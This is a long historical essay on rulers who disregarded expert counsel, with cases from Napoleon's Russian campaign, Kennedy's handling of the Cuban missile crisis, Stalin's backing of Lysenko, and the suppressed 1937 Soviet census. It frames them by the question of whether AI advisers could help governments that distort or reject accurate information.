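# Rulers who ignored counsel that contradicted their ideology or interests

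## What it means for a ruler to ignore counsel

A ruler ignores counsel when a well-informed adviser tells him that a policy is dangerous or failing, and he continues it anyway. One example is Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. Armand de Caulaincourt, a general in Napoleon's inner circle, had been French ambassador to Russia from 1807 to 1811, and he spoke out against the plan to invade, according to History of War's *General Armand-Augustin-Louis, marquis de Caulaincourt*. At Vilna, with the army already on the march, he told Napoleon that the war was "ill-advised, dangerous" and would ruin the army and France. This account comes from the writer François de Chateaubriand, who was not there. Napoleon went on to Moscow. When his army recrossed the Berezina River in retreat, it had 27,000 soldiers fit to fight, according to Russian Life (2012), out of an invading force of several hundred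 thousand.

Counsel here means any information, warning or recommendation, even a bare statistic, that a ruler receives from someone placed to know, such as an ambassador, a general or a doctor. Rulers ignore it out of haste or bad judgement, but also because it contradicts their ideology or interests. Ideology means a doctrine that the ruler holds or has to profess. Interests are what the ruler personally stands to gain or lose, above all power, safety and reputation. The two are hard to separate in practice. A ruler who rose to power on a doctrine loses standing when it fails, so he may defend it for both reasons, and outsiders can seldom tell which mattered more.

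### From fact to decision

For a fact to change a policy, four things have to happen:

1. Someone knows the fact.
2. Someone tells the ruler.
3. The ruler believes it.
4. The ruler acts on it.

A harvest report can go wrong at every step. A hypothetical ruler has merged his country's small village plots into large farms because his party teaches that large farms grow more grain. The northern province harvested 100,000 tonnes last year and 70,000 this year.

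Perhaps nobody knows the true size of the crop. The province has no working scales, and the inspectors estimate it by looking at the fields in July, before a wet August rots part of the crop. Everyone from the inspectors to the ruler sincerely believes the figure of 100,000 tonnes.

An inspector may weigh the grain but report an inflated 95,000 because his predecessor lost his post for reporting a fall. The governor, who has promised the capital a record, raises the figure to 110,000. The ruler then orders the export of grain that does not exist, and he would do so even if he sincerely wanted to feed the province.

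A ruler may also receive the true figure and not believe it. He reasons that large farms cannot yield less, so the peasants must have hidden 30,000 tonnes, and he sends the police to search their barns.

A ruler may also believe the figure but leave the merged farms as they are, because breaking them up would mean admitting that a rival who opposed the merger was right. He might buy foreign grain to get through the winter, which would relieve the hunger without fixing its cause.

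Distorted information, such as the inspector and the governor produced, is falsified, softened or withheld before it reaches the ruler. Rejected information is accurate and reaches the ruler, but he disbelieves it or does not act on it. Suppressed information is accurate, but the ruler hides it from others after receiving it. In the example, he reads the figure of 70,000, locks the report away and announces a good harvest. Suppression does further harm because neighbouring provinces do not know to send grain and next year's officials plan from a false figure.

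The difference matters because the remedies differ. An honest statistician, or a satellite that measured the crop from above, would correct distorted reports. Neither would necessarily persuade a ruler who is sure of his doctrine, though he might trust a satellite sooner than an inspector with a career to protect. Nor would they sway a ruler who already knows the truth and prefers his farms, and a ruler who hides bad figures can hide more accurate ones just as easily. People who think about advanced AI ask about past rulers because governments may come to rely on AI advisers, systems they consult for facts, forecasts or recommendations before a decision. A well-informed AI adviser could prevent much of the harm if past rulers went wrong mainly because nobody told them the truth, but it might change very little if they heard the truth and refused it.

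Real cases can be hard to judge. A ruler who punishes bad news teaches his officials to distort it, for reasons that economists and political scientists have modelled, so "nobody told me" is a weak defence when he made it dangerous to tell him. He also has some reason to doubt true reports, because he cannot distinguish an honest report of a poor harvest from a lazy governor's excuse. After a disaster, the ruler has a motive to claim that nobody warned him and his advisers have a motive to claim that they did, so documents written before the event are much stronger evidence than memoirs.

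### Two traps in reading the cases

People remember refusals of counsel mostly when they end badly. Suppose a hundred rulers override their experts, and eighty of the decisions turn out well or do no harm while twenty end in disaster. Historians will write mostly about the twenty, and someone who reads only those histories will conclude that overriding experts leads to ruin, although here it did so one time in five. Stalin's refusal to believe warnings of the German attack in 1941 and Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward are famous because of their death tolls. Such cases can teach a good deal about the step at which counsel failed, but they cannot establish how often refusing it is a mistake. Collections of such cases also leave out rulers who followed their experts into disaster.

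Hindsight also distorts the cases. Rulers hear a great deal of advice, much of it contradictory, and after the event anyone can find the memorandum that turned out to be right. "Historians have the comfort of knowing how past wars played out," the strategy scholar Eliot Cohen remarked in 2005, as quoted by the *Claremont Review of Books* in *Supreme Command*. The occupation of Iraq, a war he had supported, was then going badly. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn write, in a 2021 article on American civil-military relations that the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, that presidents struggle less with whether to listen to the generals than with which generals to listen to. In 2006 some distinguished officers advised George W. Bush to send more troops to Iraq and others advised against it, and both groups were offering their best professional judgement.

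A fair judgment of the ruler depends on whether the adviser had evidence that his rivals lacked, whether the ruler could have checked it at the time, and whether he tried. It also helps somewhat to know whether the same ruler or a successor later changed policy in the direction the adviser had urged, because such a reversal means that the government itself came to accept the advice, whatever historians think of it.

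### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs, October 1962

President John F. Kennedy overrode his senior military advisers during the Cuban missile crisis, and later opinion has largely been that he was right. He taped his meetings, so the evidence is unusually good.

American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba in mid-October. On the morning of 19 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services and their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, agreed to recommend a massive surprise air strike on Cuban military targets. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) prints the conversation they then had at the White House.

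Kennedy's argument started with Berlin, whose western half the United States and its allies held deep inside East Germany. He thought an American strike on Cuba would kill Russians, and that the Soviet government could not let that pass after all its public statements. It would probably seize Berlin, leaving him no alternative but to fire nuclear weapons. He expected the European allies, who cared about Berlin and hardly at all about Cuba, to blame Washington for the loss. He admitted that a naval blockade of Cuba might lead the Soviets to blockade Berlin, and said he had no satisfactory options.

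The Chiefs disputed his forecast. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force expected no reprisal, provided the United States made clear that it would fight for Berlin. He said a blockade would "lead right into war" on worse terms, and he compared it with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Admiral George Anderson pointed out that a blockade would do nothing about the weapons already on the island. But Taylor conceded that a strike might miss some of the missiles and would damage the alliances, and General David Shoup of the Marines wondered how to justify an attack when the country had lived for months under a far greater threat from missiles in Russia. LeMay was also wrong to warn that the mobile missiles would disappear into the woods if the Americans delayed. Naftali and Zelikow note that they were far too large for that, though officials took a few more days to realise this.

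History News Network says Kennedy revealed a decision at the meeting and did not consult. The tape only partly supports this. He clearly favoured a blockade, but he also asked how effective a strike would be and when the Air Force could launch one. Naftali and Zelikow judge that he came away less sure of the blockade. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who had switched overnight from favouring no action to favouring a surprise attack, recorded privately that Kennedy asked him to keep the air strike option open.

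Kennedy also had competing counsel. At a National Security Council meeting the next day, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that a blockade would cause the least trouble with allies and would avoid a sudden move that might escalate to general war. *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), published by the site JFK: The Last Speech, records Kennedy raising the objection to the blockade he preferred, that more missiles would become operational while the ships waited. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21* shows that he was still discussing with a general that day how many aircraft a strike would need.

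Kennedy chose the blockade, but the Chiefs kept pressing for an attack, and on 27 October they recommended one no later than the 29th. Taylor returned from the White House that evening and told his colleagues that Kennedy had been "seized with the idea" of trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, and that the president seemed to be the only person there in favour, according to the State Department's notes for 27 October. The next morning LeMay wanted to see the president to urge an attack on Monday. About half an hour into the Chiefs' meeting, they heard that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had announced a withdrawal. LeMay suspected a charade, according to the State Department's notes for 28 October.

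Neither Kennedy nor the Chiefs knew how dangerous an invasion would have been. Soviet evidence that emerged decades later indicated that there were nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba that American intelligence had never identified, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Time magazine reports that there were 162 Soviet warheads in all, and that Fidel Castro had already urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. When the Chiefs made their recommendation, they believed, based on a CIA estimate, that the warheads had not yet arrived. This was a failure at the first step, because nobody in Washington knew the warheads were there. Kennedy's choice looks better in hindsight than he could have known it to be, and he deserves credit only for foreseeing that a strike might set off a chain of reprisals he could not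 control.

The hindsight problem applies to Kennedy as well. If a clash at sea had led to war, historians would now be asking why he ignored the warning that LeMay, the most experienced bomber commander in the country, gave him on 19 October. Even so, his refusal differs from the harvest ruler's. He accepted the photographs and the estimates but rejected a recommendation that depended on a prediction of Soviet behaviour, a subject on which generals had no special authority. His choice also did not obviously protect him. The minutes list serious political trouble at home among the drawbacks of a blockade, and LeMay told him that many citizens would think it weak.

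### Cohen's case for questioning experts

Three years before his remark about historians, Cohen published *Supreme Command*, a study of how civilian leaders should deal with generals in wartime. He argued against what he called the "normal" theory, derived from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, in which civilians set the goals of a war and leave the fighting to the professionals. Cohen held that any military detail can have political consequences, so no fixed line separates political from military matters, and a leader has to be free to ask about everything.

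Cohen's examples were Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. The historian Geoffrey Parker (2002), in *Fighting Men*, quotes Cohen's name for their method, the "unequal dialogue", in which leader and general both speak bluntly and repeatedly, and the leader has the last word. In January 1941, for example, Churchill read a gloomy account of an exercise in which the Germans invaded Britain successfully. He wanted to know how many ships and aircraft the planners had given the enemy, what losses they had assumed and where the fuel came from. Cohen explained in an interview with PBS NewsHour, *Conversation Supreme Command*, that the answers would help decide whether Britain could risk sending tanks to North Africa.

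Questions of this kind can catch distortion, because an official who has softened a figure has to defend it in detail. Lincoln went further, as Parker recounts, by consulting junior officers and sending a trusted civilian, Charles Dana, to report on the armies from the field. A leader can question advisers closely without overruling them. Churchill badgered his chiefs of staff throughout the war, yet General Hastings Ismay, their secretary, claimed that Churchill never overruled them on a purely military question.

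The evidence for all this is thinner than the stories suggest. Margaret Warner, interviewing Cohen on PBS NewsHour, suggested that he could have hand-picked four brilliant men and asked what a country should do without one. He answered that an average politician can still apply common sense and ask basic questions. This addresses the concern about talent but not the one about selection, since neither four successes nor a collection of disasters can establish a rule. Parker objected that Cohen had studied only Western democratic leaders, and asked whether the enemies of the democracies had imposed the same dialogue on their own generals.

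Iraq was a harder test of Cohen's theory. Bush put Cohen's book on his reading list in the summer of 2002. When Cohen reissued it in 2003, he added that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had followed its model by pushing reluctant commanders towards a smaller and faster invasion. Baghdad fell quickly. But according to the *Claremont Review of Books*, by 2005 Cohen was writing that he had never imagined the high command would treat the period after combat as secondary to the invasion plan. Rumsfeld had questioned his generals hard about how to reach Baghdad, but neither he nor they had prepared properly for governing the country afterwards.

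## Stalin, Lysenko and the geneticists

Joseph Stalin, who ruled the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until he died in 1953, sometimes questioned his experts as closely as Churchill did. He once corrected a speech on heredity by Trofim Lysenko line by line, and he told Lysenko which regions would suit his wheat. Lysenko was an agronomist whose theories most Soviet geneticists thought false. Stalin sided with him, and in August 1948 the state made Lysenko's theory official doctrine and stopped research in genetics. Geneticists could not work freely again until after 1964.

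### What Lysenko claimed

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because the plant needs several weeks of cold before it will form ears, but in much of Russia the winter is harsh enough to kill it. In vernalization, a farm worker moistens the seed, keeps it cold for some weeks and sows it in spring, and the wheat ripens that summer. The effect is real, and researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied it before Lysenko, the son of a Ukrainian peasant, took it up at a breeding station in Azerbaijan in the 1920s. Lysenko claimed that it would greatly increase yields, though none of the earlier researchers had seen it do so, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019).

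Lysenko also claimed that chilling changed the plant's heredity. This relied on the inheritance of acquired traits, the idea, usually associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck, that changes during an organism's life pass to its offspring. If wheat inherited traits this way, a breeder could chill a winter variety for a few generations to get a spring variety that no longer needed chilling. Lysenko announced that he had turned a winter wheat into a spring wheat, one of several claimed breakthroughs that Siegelbaum, in *Lysenkoism in Biology*, describes as lacking scientific merit.

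Geneticists held that a plant passes on the genes carried on its chromosomes, and that cold does not alter those genes in the way a farmer wants. Seed from a chilled winter wheat therefore grows into winter wheat that needs chilling again. To get a new variety, a breeder crosses two plants with useful genes, then spends years sowing the offspring and keeping the best until they breed true.

They also objected to his methods. A plot of vernalized wheat may do better than the plot next to it only because its soil is richer, so agronomists compare many treated and untreated plots and work out how often chance alone would produce the difference. Lysenko rejected statistics. In *Soviet Biology* (Lysenko, 1950), the English text of his 1948 speech, he complained that his opponents had reduced biology to "mere statistics" and declared that "science is the enemy of chance". Without statistics, neither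 he nor the officials who read his reports could tell whether a better harvest came from the technique or the soil.

### The warning of 1929 and the order of 1931

On 11 November 1929, four experts said in the Soviet *Agricultural Paper* that vernalization was promising and advised thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. They were the breeders Petr Lisitsyn and Nikolai Tulaikov, the geneticist Andrei Sapegin and the plant physiologist Nikolai Maksimov.

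Stalin had begun forcing the peasants into collective farms, which threw agriculture into crisis, and Ukraine's commissar for agriculture was already promoting vernalization as a miracle. In 1931 the authorities ordered farms to apply it immediately, and the area under vernalized seed grew rapidly. It is unclear whether Stalin himself read the experts' article, but its warning was already in print, so the officials who gave the order could have known of it.

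In August 1931 the party and the government also demanded new crop varieties. The biologist Zhores Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko*, describes a resolution that called for replacing low-yielding crops across the whole country within two years and cut the time for breeding a variety from ten or twelve years to four or five. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, had collected seeds on five continents and was the first president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. According to Medvedev, he and most other geneticists thought the targets unrealistic.

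Accounts differ on what the geneticists told the government. Soyfer (2001) writes that the leading breeders protested, saying they needed at least 12 years to produce new varieties. Borinskaya and colleagues write that geneticists promised them in four to five years, the government's own figure. Perhaps some scientists accepted the deadline while others protested. Lysenko promised them in two to three years and soon reported successes he had not had. Officials could not quickly check any of these promises, and whenever one of Lysenko's failed, he made another.

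About six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. The commissar for agriculture then asked Vavilov to give Lysenko's work his full assistance, and Vavilov did so in good faith. By 1935 vernalization had proved far too laborious and sometimes harmful, because treated seed germinated less well. Lysenko blamed enemies for these failures.

### The arrests

Stalin found that explanation appealing because his own campaign of terror rested on the same idea. Vavilov lost the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1935. In April 1937 Lysenko complained to the academy's governing board that its leaders gave his work too little support. Soon afterwards the state shot the president, Aleksandr Muralov, and his two deputies. It shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges between 1936 and 1938. Lysenko became president in 1938. Medvedev lists Tulaikov, who had asked for tests in 1929,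 among the critics of Lysenko who died in camps and prisons.

The remaining geneticists kept presenting evidence. *Genetics in the Soviet Union*, on the Marxists Internet Archive, prints a speech from a 1939 genetics conference describing how American researchers had used genetic theory to raise maize yields by crossing. American farmers had sown more than 15 million acres by this method in 1938, and the US Department of Agriculture credited it with an extra two and a half million tons. The whole Soviet maize crop covered about five million acres.

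In June 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, wrote to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accusing Vavilov of making anti-Soviet statements. According to Medvedev, the Politburo, the party's top committee, had twice discussed the criticism of Vavilov without reaching a decision. In July 1940 the government sent Vavilov to collect plants in western Ukraine, and in August the police arrested him there, in the countryside, almost without witnesses. Neither Stalin nor Lysenko signed any of the papers, which Medvedev takes as a sign that someone wanted to conceal their part in it. A court sentenced Vavilov to death in 1941, but the authorities reduced the sentence to twenty years in prison. He starved to death in a prison in Saratov in January 1943.

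At least ten leading researchers from Nikolai Vavilov's plant institute were shot or died in prison, and others spent years in prison or exile. These arrests gave agronomists across the country a reason to report what Lysenko wanted to hear.

### Bad news from Lysenko himself

After the war, biologists and plant breeders sent the party's Central Committee many letters complaining that Lysenko bullied his critics. Another famine killed about two million people. In December 1946 Stalin called Lysenko to the Kremlin and gave him seed of branched wheat, a type from Georgia with unusually large ears. The wheat grew well only when sown thinly on rich soil, and its flour contained too little gluten for bread. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to farm it had failed, but he promised to solve the problem in two or three years by "retraining" the plant.

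On 27 October 1947 Lysenko sent Stalin the results of the first harvest, and they were bad. The table compares them with ordinary yields and with what he had promised.

| Wheat | Kilograms per hectare | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wheat, typical Soviet harvest | 700–800 | Borinskaya and colleagues |
| Ordinary wheat, exceptionally good conditions | 2,000 | Borinskaya and colleagues |
| Branched wheat, Odessa, 1947 | 500 | Medvedev |
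| Branched wheat, Moscow region, 1947 | 400–3,000 | Medvedev |
| Branched wheat, Omsk, 1947 | none (frost) | Medvedev |
| Branched wheat, Lysenko's promise to Stalin | 10,000 or 15,000 | Medvedev; Borinskaya and colleagues |

The two accounts give different figures for the promised yield, but even the lower one is more than twelve times an ordinary harvest. The Odessa crop was about half the regional average.

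In most of his letter, Lysenko appealed for help against the geneticists. He wrote that "bourgeois genetics" had nothing to do with farming and served eugenics and racism, and he asked for administrative measures in research and teaching.

Stalin replied four days later and blamed the choice of site. Branched wheat was a southern plant that needed sun and moisture, he wrote, and Odessa was too dry and Moscow too dark, so Lysenko should try Kiev or western Ukraine. He then ruled on the scientific dispute in three sentences. He called Ivan Michurin's theory the only scientific one. Michurin was a Russian fruit breeder whose name Lysenko had borrowed for his own ideas. Stalin added that those who denied the inheritance of acquired traits did not deserve discussion, and that "the future belongs to Michurin".

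Medvedev, a harsh critic of Lysenko, calls the advice about sites sensible, and a careful agronomist might also have wanted a second trial further west. But Stalin knew that the crop had failed, because Lysenko, who had the most reason to hide it, had told him. Stalin looked for a local cause and still did not doubt the theory behind the experiment. This was rejected information that failed at the third step, belief. In November he sent copies of Lysenko's report to the whole Politburo. A larger sowing in 1948 also failed, and this time the newspapers did not report it.

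### The session of August 1948

Another warning came from inside the party on 10 April 1948, when Yuri Zhdanov, the young chemist who headed the Central Committee's science section, criticised Lysenko in a lecture to party officials. Zhdanov's father, Andrei, ranked second to Stalin. Lysenko complained to Stalin and then offered to resign as president of the agricultural academy.

The Politburo discussed the lecture at the end of May. Dmitri Shepilov, a senior propaganda official, claimed in his memoirs that he criticised Lysenko to Stalin's face and that Stalin replied that they must support Lysenko and crush the geneticists. Shepilov had an obvious motive to portray himself as brave. But the minister Vyacheslav Malyshev wrote in his diary that at a second meeting, on 31 May, Stalin said Lysenko had made mistakes "as a scientist and as a person" and needed supervision, but that nobody should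 try to destroy him. Stalin had evidently heard the criticism and accepted part of it. Yuri Zhdanov wrote to Stalin in July to recant. In his 1948 letter to the Central Committee, which *Pravda* printed in August, Zhdanov blamed his error on a "university habit" of stating his own views.

Stalin had Lysenko give a report on biology to a session of the agricultural academy, and he edited the draft himself. The historians Vladimir Esakov and Kirill Rossianov found the marked copy in the party archive in the early 1990s. Stalin removed a whole section on the false foundations of "bourgeois biology". Next to Lysenko's statement that all science has a class character he wrote, "Ha, ha, ha ... and mathematics? And Darwin?" He changed "bourgeois" to "idealist" or "reactionary" throughout. He also added a sentence saying that in the disputes of the early twentieth century Lamarck's followers had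 been closer to the truth than those of August Weismann, the German biologist who denied that acquired traits pass to offspring.

About 700 people attended the session, which opened in Moscow on 31 July. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. One of them, the physiologist Boris Zavadovskii, pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye bred by geneticists. Lysenko told the audience that genetics had no place in practical farming even in the United States, although participants in the 1939 conference had heard the figures for American maize. He ended his report with the words of Stalin's private letter, almost unchanged, without naming Stalin as their author.

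Until the last day, some of the geneticists may have believed that they were taking part in a scientific discussion. Then Lysenko announced, in *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report, and the audience rose to applaud. According to Medvedev, this was false and Stalin had told him to say it. Three of the eight defenders of genetics recanted immediately and four did so later. The geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him. Anton Zhebrak, a wheat geneticist who had run the Central Committee's science section in 1946, wrote to *Pravda* that as a party member he could not keep views that the Central Committee had found erroneous. *Dear Teacher*, a contemporary article in Time, reported the letter.

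Universities and institutes dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, 66 of them professors, and several thousand people in all lost their jobs or rank. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother and the president of the Academy of Sciences, endorsed Lysenko's ideas in public but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful". His compromise let him handle the purge of the academy's institutes, which lost fewer staff than the universities did. Other communist governments, including China's, copied Lysenko's doctrine.

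### From Stalin's doubts to Khrushchev's fall

Lysenko's position weakened before Stalin died. In *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, Pollock (2009) traces harsh criticism of him inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years, using papers that officials prepared for its Secretariat in April and August 1952. Pollock connects this criticism with a wider shift in official ideology from *partiinost'*, loyalty to the party line, towards *nauchnost'*, scientific truthfulness. In 1952 a botanical journal published two attacks on Lysenko's theory of species, and Borinskaya and colleagues write that Stalin had permitted one of them. Prezent had already lost his posts in 1951, though Pollock thinks this had more to do with the campaign against "cosmopolitans", whose targets were often Jewish, than with biology.

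Stalin never withdrew the doctrine of 1948, and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, restored Lysenko's influence. Lysenko promised Khrushchev larger harvests, as he had promised Stalin. Warnings were easier to give because Khrushchev had relaxed the terror, and many researchers and farm workers who had seen Lysenko's techniques fail wrote to the authorities. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the leadership to end his control of biology. They included Lev Landau and two other future Nobel laureates in physics, as well as the nuclear weapons scientists Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zel'dovich, whose judgement the government relied on for its defence.

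Khrushchev knew what the country's best scientists thought of Lysenko and made some concessions to them, but he did not change his own mind. The government removed Lysenko as president of the agricultural academy, and in 1956–57 some geneticists found shelter in laboratories inside physics institutes. Khrushchev still kept Lysenko as his personal adviser on agriculture, and in July 1964 he threatened to disband the Academy of Sciences.

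According to Pollock, the party fully rejected Lysenko's promises only after the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Genetics returned to schools and universities. *Академик Трофим Лысенко* (2023), a sympathetic article in a Moscow law school's journal, records that Lysenko remained director of the Institute of Genetics, Vavilov's old post, until 1965. His supporters continued to run the agricultural academy and many farming colleges. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, was the academy's president until 1978.

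### Why Stalin chose Lysenko

One common explanation for Stalin's support of Lysenko is Marxist doctrine. Lysenko described the dispute as a battle between two ideologies, and his theory suited a party that hoped to transform nature and people by changing their conditions. But the Soviet government had supported genetics generously in the 1920s, and in February 1930 Vavilov wrote to a colleague abroad that the demand for science was "incredible". The American geneticist Hermann Muller opposed Lysenko from the mid-1930s and remained a communist. When Stalin edited Lysenko's draft speech in 1948, he laughed at the claim that all science had a class character and removed the word "bourgeois".

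The history of other sciences weakens this explanation further. Kojevnikov (1997), in *Игры сталинской демократии и идеологические дискуссии в советской науке*, notes that the party counted five disputes as its achievements between 1947 and 1951, in philosophy, biology, linguistics, physiology and political economy. In linguistics the party had backed Nikolai Marr's "new doctrine of language", which was as revolutionary and anti-Western as Lysenko's biology. In 1950 it dropped Marr's doctrine for the comparative linguistics that scholars used abroad. If Marxism had required the party to choose Lysenko, it should also have required it to keep Marr. The historian David Joravsky called this kind of inconsistency astonishing in a regime that wanted uniformity, though he added that Stalin saw no contradiction in it.

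A second explanation is that Stalin was a Lamarckian. Medvedev argues that Lysenko supplied evidence, sometimes falsified, for what Stalin already believed. Stalin had expressed Lamarckian views in a 1906 article, and like many people at the time he associated genes with racial doctrines. He also kept greenhouses at his country houses and was proud of growing lemons near Moscow. Akaky Mgeladze, a party leader from Georgia, where lemons grow outdoors, recalled being made to eat slice after slice and praise each one.

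The documents support Medvedev well. The letter of October 1947 and the sentence Stalin added to the speech were written at the time, and neither was meant to impress later readers. Stalin's belief therefore explains why a failed harvest did not shake his support for Lysenko. It does not explain Lysenko's initial rise, since officials in Ukraine promoted vernalization before Stalin took an interest, or Khrushchev's support, which Medvedev attributes to impulsiveness.

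Agricultural crisis can explain only part of Lysenko's success. He rose during collectivization, recovered during the hunger that followed the war, and won Khrushchev over with new promises of grain. Each time the leaders needed food quickly, and the geneticists could honestly offer only slow work. Lysenko also gave them people to blame, which served Stalin's interest in a way that no honest adviser could. Borinskaya and colleagues think that the postwar famine required an explanation and culprits. But a ruler who cared only about grain would have lost interest in branched wheat after the Odessa harvest and wanted to hear more about American maize.

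Rivalry among scientists and politicians also mattered. Kojevnikov argues that party officials brought the rituals of party meetings, above all public criticism and self-criticism, into academic life, and that scientists used them to fight their own battles and asked politicians to decide between them. These contests followed set rules, but the rules did not determine who won. Lysenko was good at them, and he wrote to Stalin at the right moments. His case also gave Georgy Malenkov, a rival of Andrei Zhdanov, a chance to regain his place in the party Secretariat. Rivalry explains the timing of the 1948 session better than its result, because by then Stalin had already written to Lysenko taking his side.

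These explanations are compatible. Lysenko rose to power because the country needed grain, and he stayed there after his methods had failed mainly because of Stalin's own beliefs.

### The conference that never met

Soviet ideologists also attacked modern physics. They called relativity theory and quantum mechanics idealist, the same charge Lysenko made against genetics. A committee prepared a national conference of physicists for 1949, but it never took place, and physicists kept their theories.

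The usual explanation is that the atomic bomb saved the physicists. Borinskaya and colleagues state that only the military importance of nuclear research stopped the session. In the best-known version, which David Holloway tells in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), leading physicists warned Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the bomb project, that the conference would damage it. Beria took the matter to Stalin, who agreed to call it off and said that they could always shoot the physicists later. The line became a chapter title in Pollock's *Stalin and the Soviet science wars*. People passed the remark on by word of mouth, so it is much weaker evidence than the letter to Lysenko.

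There is also some circumstantial evidence. In a February 1946 speech, Stalin said Soviet scientists would soon overtake their foreign rivals if they got the help they needed, and the next month the government tripled the science budget. Medvedev believes Stalin had learned from the American bomb that research depended more on resources than on ideology. He also thinks Stalin expected Lysenko to do for biology what Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific director, was doing for physics. If so, the respect for science that protected the physicists also helped to ruin the geneticists, because Stalin thought Lysenko was the real scientist.

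Kojevnikov doubts that physics was ever about to meet the same fate as biology. He found that the dispute in physics grew more out of institutional and personal conflicts than out of theory. Dozens of disciplines held discussions of this kind between 1947 and 1952. In chemistry the academic leadership ran the discussion and stayed in charge, and the one in cosmogony, the study of how planets and stars formed, was largely academic. Only five discussions had official approval at the highest level, and physics was not among them. Linguistics was better off after the campaign, even though it had no atomic bomb project to protect it. On this evidence, biology needs a special explanation. Historians had not settled the question by 1999, when Kojevnikov and Gennady Gorelik published a dialogue about what had saved Soviet physics.

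Even so, the bomb may well have decided the matter in 1949, because a failed bomb would have been harder to explain away than a failed crop. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb that August. If the test had failed, Stalin and Beria would have known the same day. When the branched wheat failed, Stalin could blame the dry soil of Odessa and the weak sun of Moscow, and ask Lysenko to try again near Kiev.

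## The Soviet census of 1937

In January 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet Union had 168 million people at the end of 1933. Three years later, census-takers counted 162 million, which contradicted Stalin's figure and pointed to a famine that his government had concealed. The government annulled the census, kept the results secret for half a century and shot the official who had reported them.

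The famine of 1932–33 grew out of collectivization. The 1932 harvest was poor, and Stalin demanded heavy deliveries of grain to sell abroad and pay for industry. *Stalin Juggled Census Figures, Magazine Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported the Soviet demographer Mark Tolts's account that officials in many places took all the grain and whole families died in the villages. Hunger was worst in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, the North Caucasus and the lower Volga.

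### Where the 168 million came from

Mikhail Kurman, who worked in the central statistical office, remembered that its population estimate was about 8 million lower than Stalin's figure and that Stalin had raised it on his own initiative. When the head of the office spoke to him about the figure, Stalin replied that he knew himself which figure to give. Tolts (2001) repeats the story in *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* and cites an archival estimate of 160,465,200 for the start of 1934, about 7.5 million below Stalin's number.

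Kurman wrote his memoirs after years in the camps, so they are weaker evidence than a document from 1934 would be. Wheatcroft (2000), in *A Note on Demographic Data as an Indicator of the Tragedy*, instead writes that Ivan Kraval, who later headed the office, supplied the inflated figures to a commission preparing the second five-year plan, and that Stalin and his prime minister, Molotov, then quoted them. If Kurman is right, Stalin knew that the number was false when he announced it, whereas in Wheatcroft's account his own officials had misled him.

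### Why the running tally was too high

Between censuses, statisticians estimate the population by starting from the last count, adding registered births, subtracting registered deaths and adjusting for migration. Suppose a district has 100,000 people at a census, and over the next ten years 40,000 are born and 25,000 die. The true population is then 115,000. If registrars miss 5,000 of the deaths, the estimate is 120,000, and the error remains until the next census.

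Soviet death records were incomplete for several reasons. Some offices ran out of registration books in the spring of 1933, though Wheatcroft thinks local statisticians later corrected for most of this. The statistical office received no reports of executions or of deaths among prisoners and exiles. Many Kazakh herders also left the country without appearing in the figures.

In a decree of September 1935, Stalin and Molotov blamed the opposite error, accusing priests, kulaks (the party's word for rich peasants) and other enemies in the registry offices of recording deaths twice and leaving out births. If that had been true, the tally would have been too low, and a census would have found more people than expected.

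### Kraval's report

The government had planned a census for 1933 and postponed it several times. Stalin edited the census form himself. The count had to take place in a single day, which required 1.2 million enumerators, according to *Полвека под грифом «секретно»* (Zhiromskaya, Kiselev and Polyakov, 1996). They recorded everyone present in the country at midnight between 5 and 6 January 1937.

In *1937 – Report on the Census*, dated 11 February, Kraval gave Stalin and Molotov a preliminary population total of 162,003,225, including the contingents of the army and the NKVD, the secret police. He presented much of this as good news. The population had grown by 15 million since December 1926, about 1 per cent a year, faster than in England, Germany, France or the United States. The urban population had almost doubled, from 26.3 million to 51.9 million. These figures imply that the rural population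 had fallen by more than 10 million.

Kraval admitted that the census total, 162 million, was far below what the office had expected. He blamed the running tally, which was based on a published figure of 165.7 million for 1 January 1933. If both figures were right, the country had lost 3.7 million people in four years. Stalin's figure of 168 million, given three years before the census, was 6 million too high by the same count. By the time of the census the tally had reached about 170 million, about 8 million more than the census found.

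Kraval was right that the tally was inflated, but he was evasive about who was missing. He sorted the regions into five groups. The fifth held farming regions with "unfavourable indices of population movement", including Ukraine outside the industrial Donbass, Kazakhstan, the Russian parts of the North Caucasus and several regions on the Volga. He blamed the victims, describing these as the places where "kulak resistance to collectivisation was most vicious and sharp". In the Dnepropetrovsk region of Ukraine, the rural population had fallen by 26.3 per cent. The published text does not use the word famine, but Stalin and Molotov hardly needed to be told of it. *The 1937 census and the limits of Stalinist rule* (Merridale, 1996) notes that the police had reported on the famine at length and that people in the stricken areas had sent Moscow pleas for relief.

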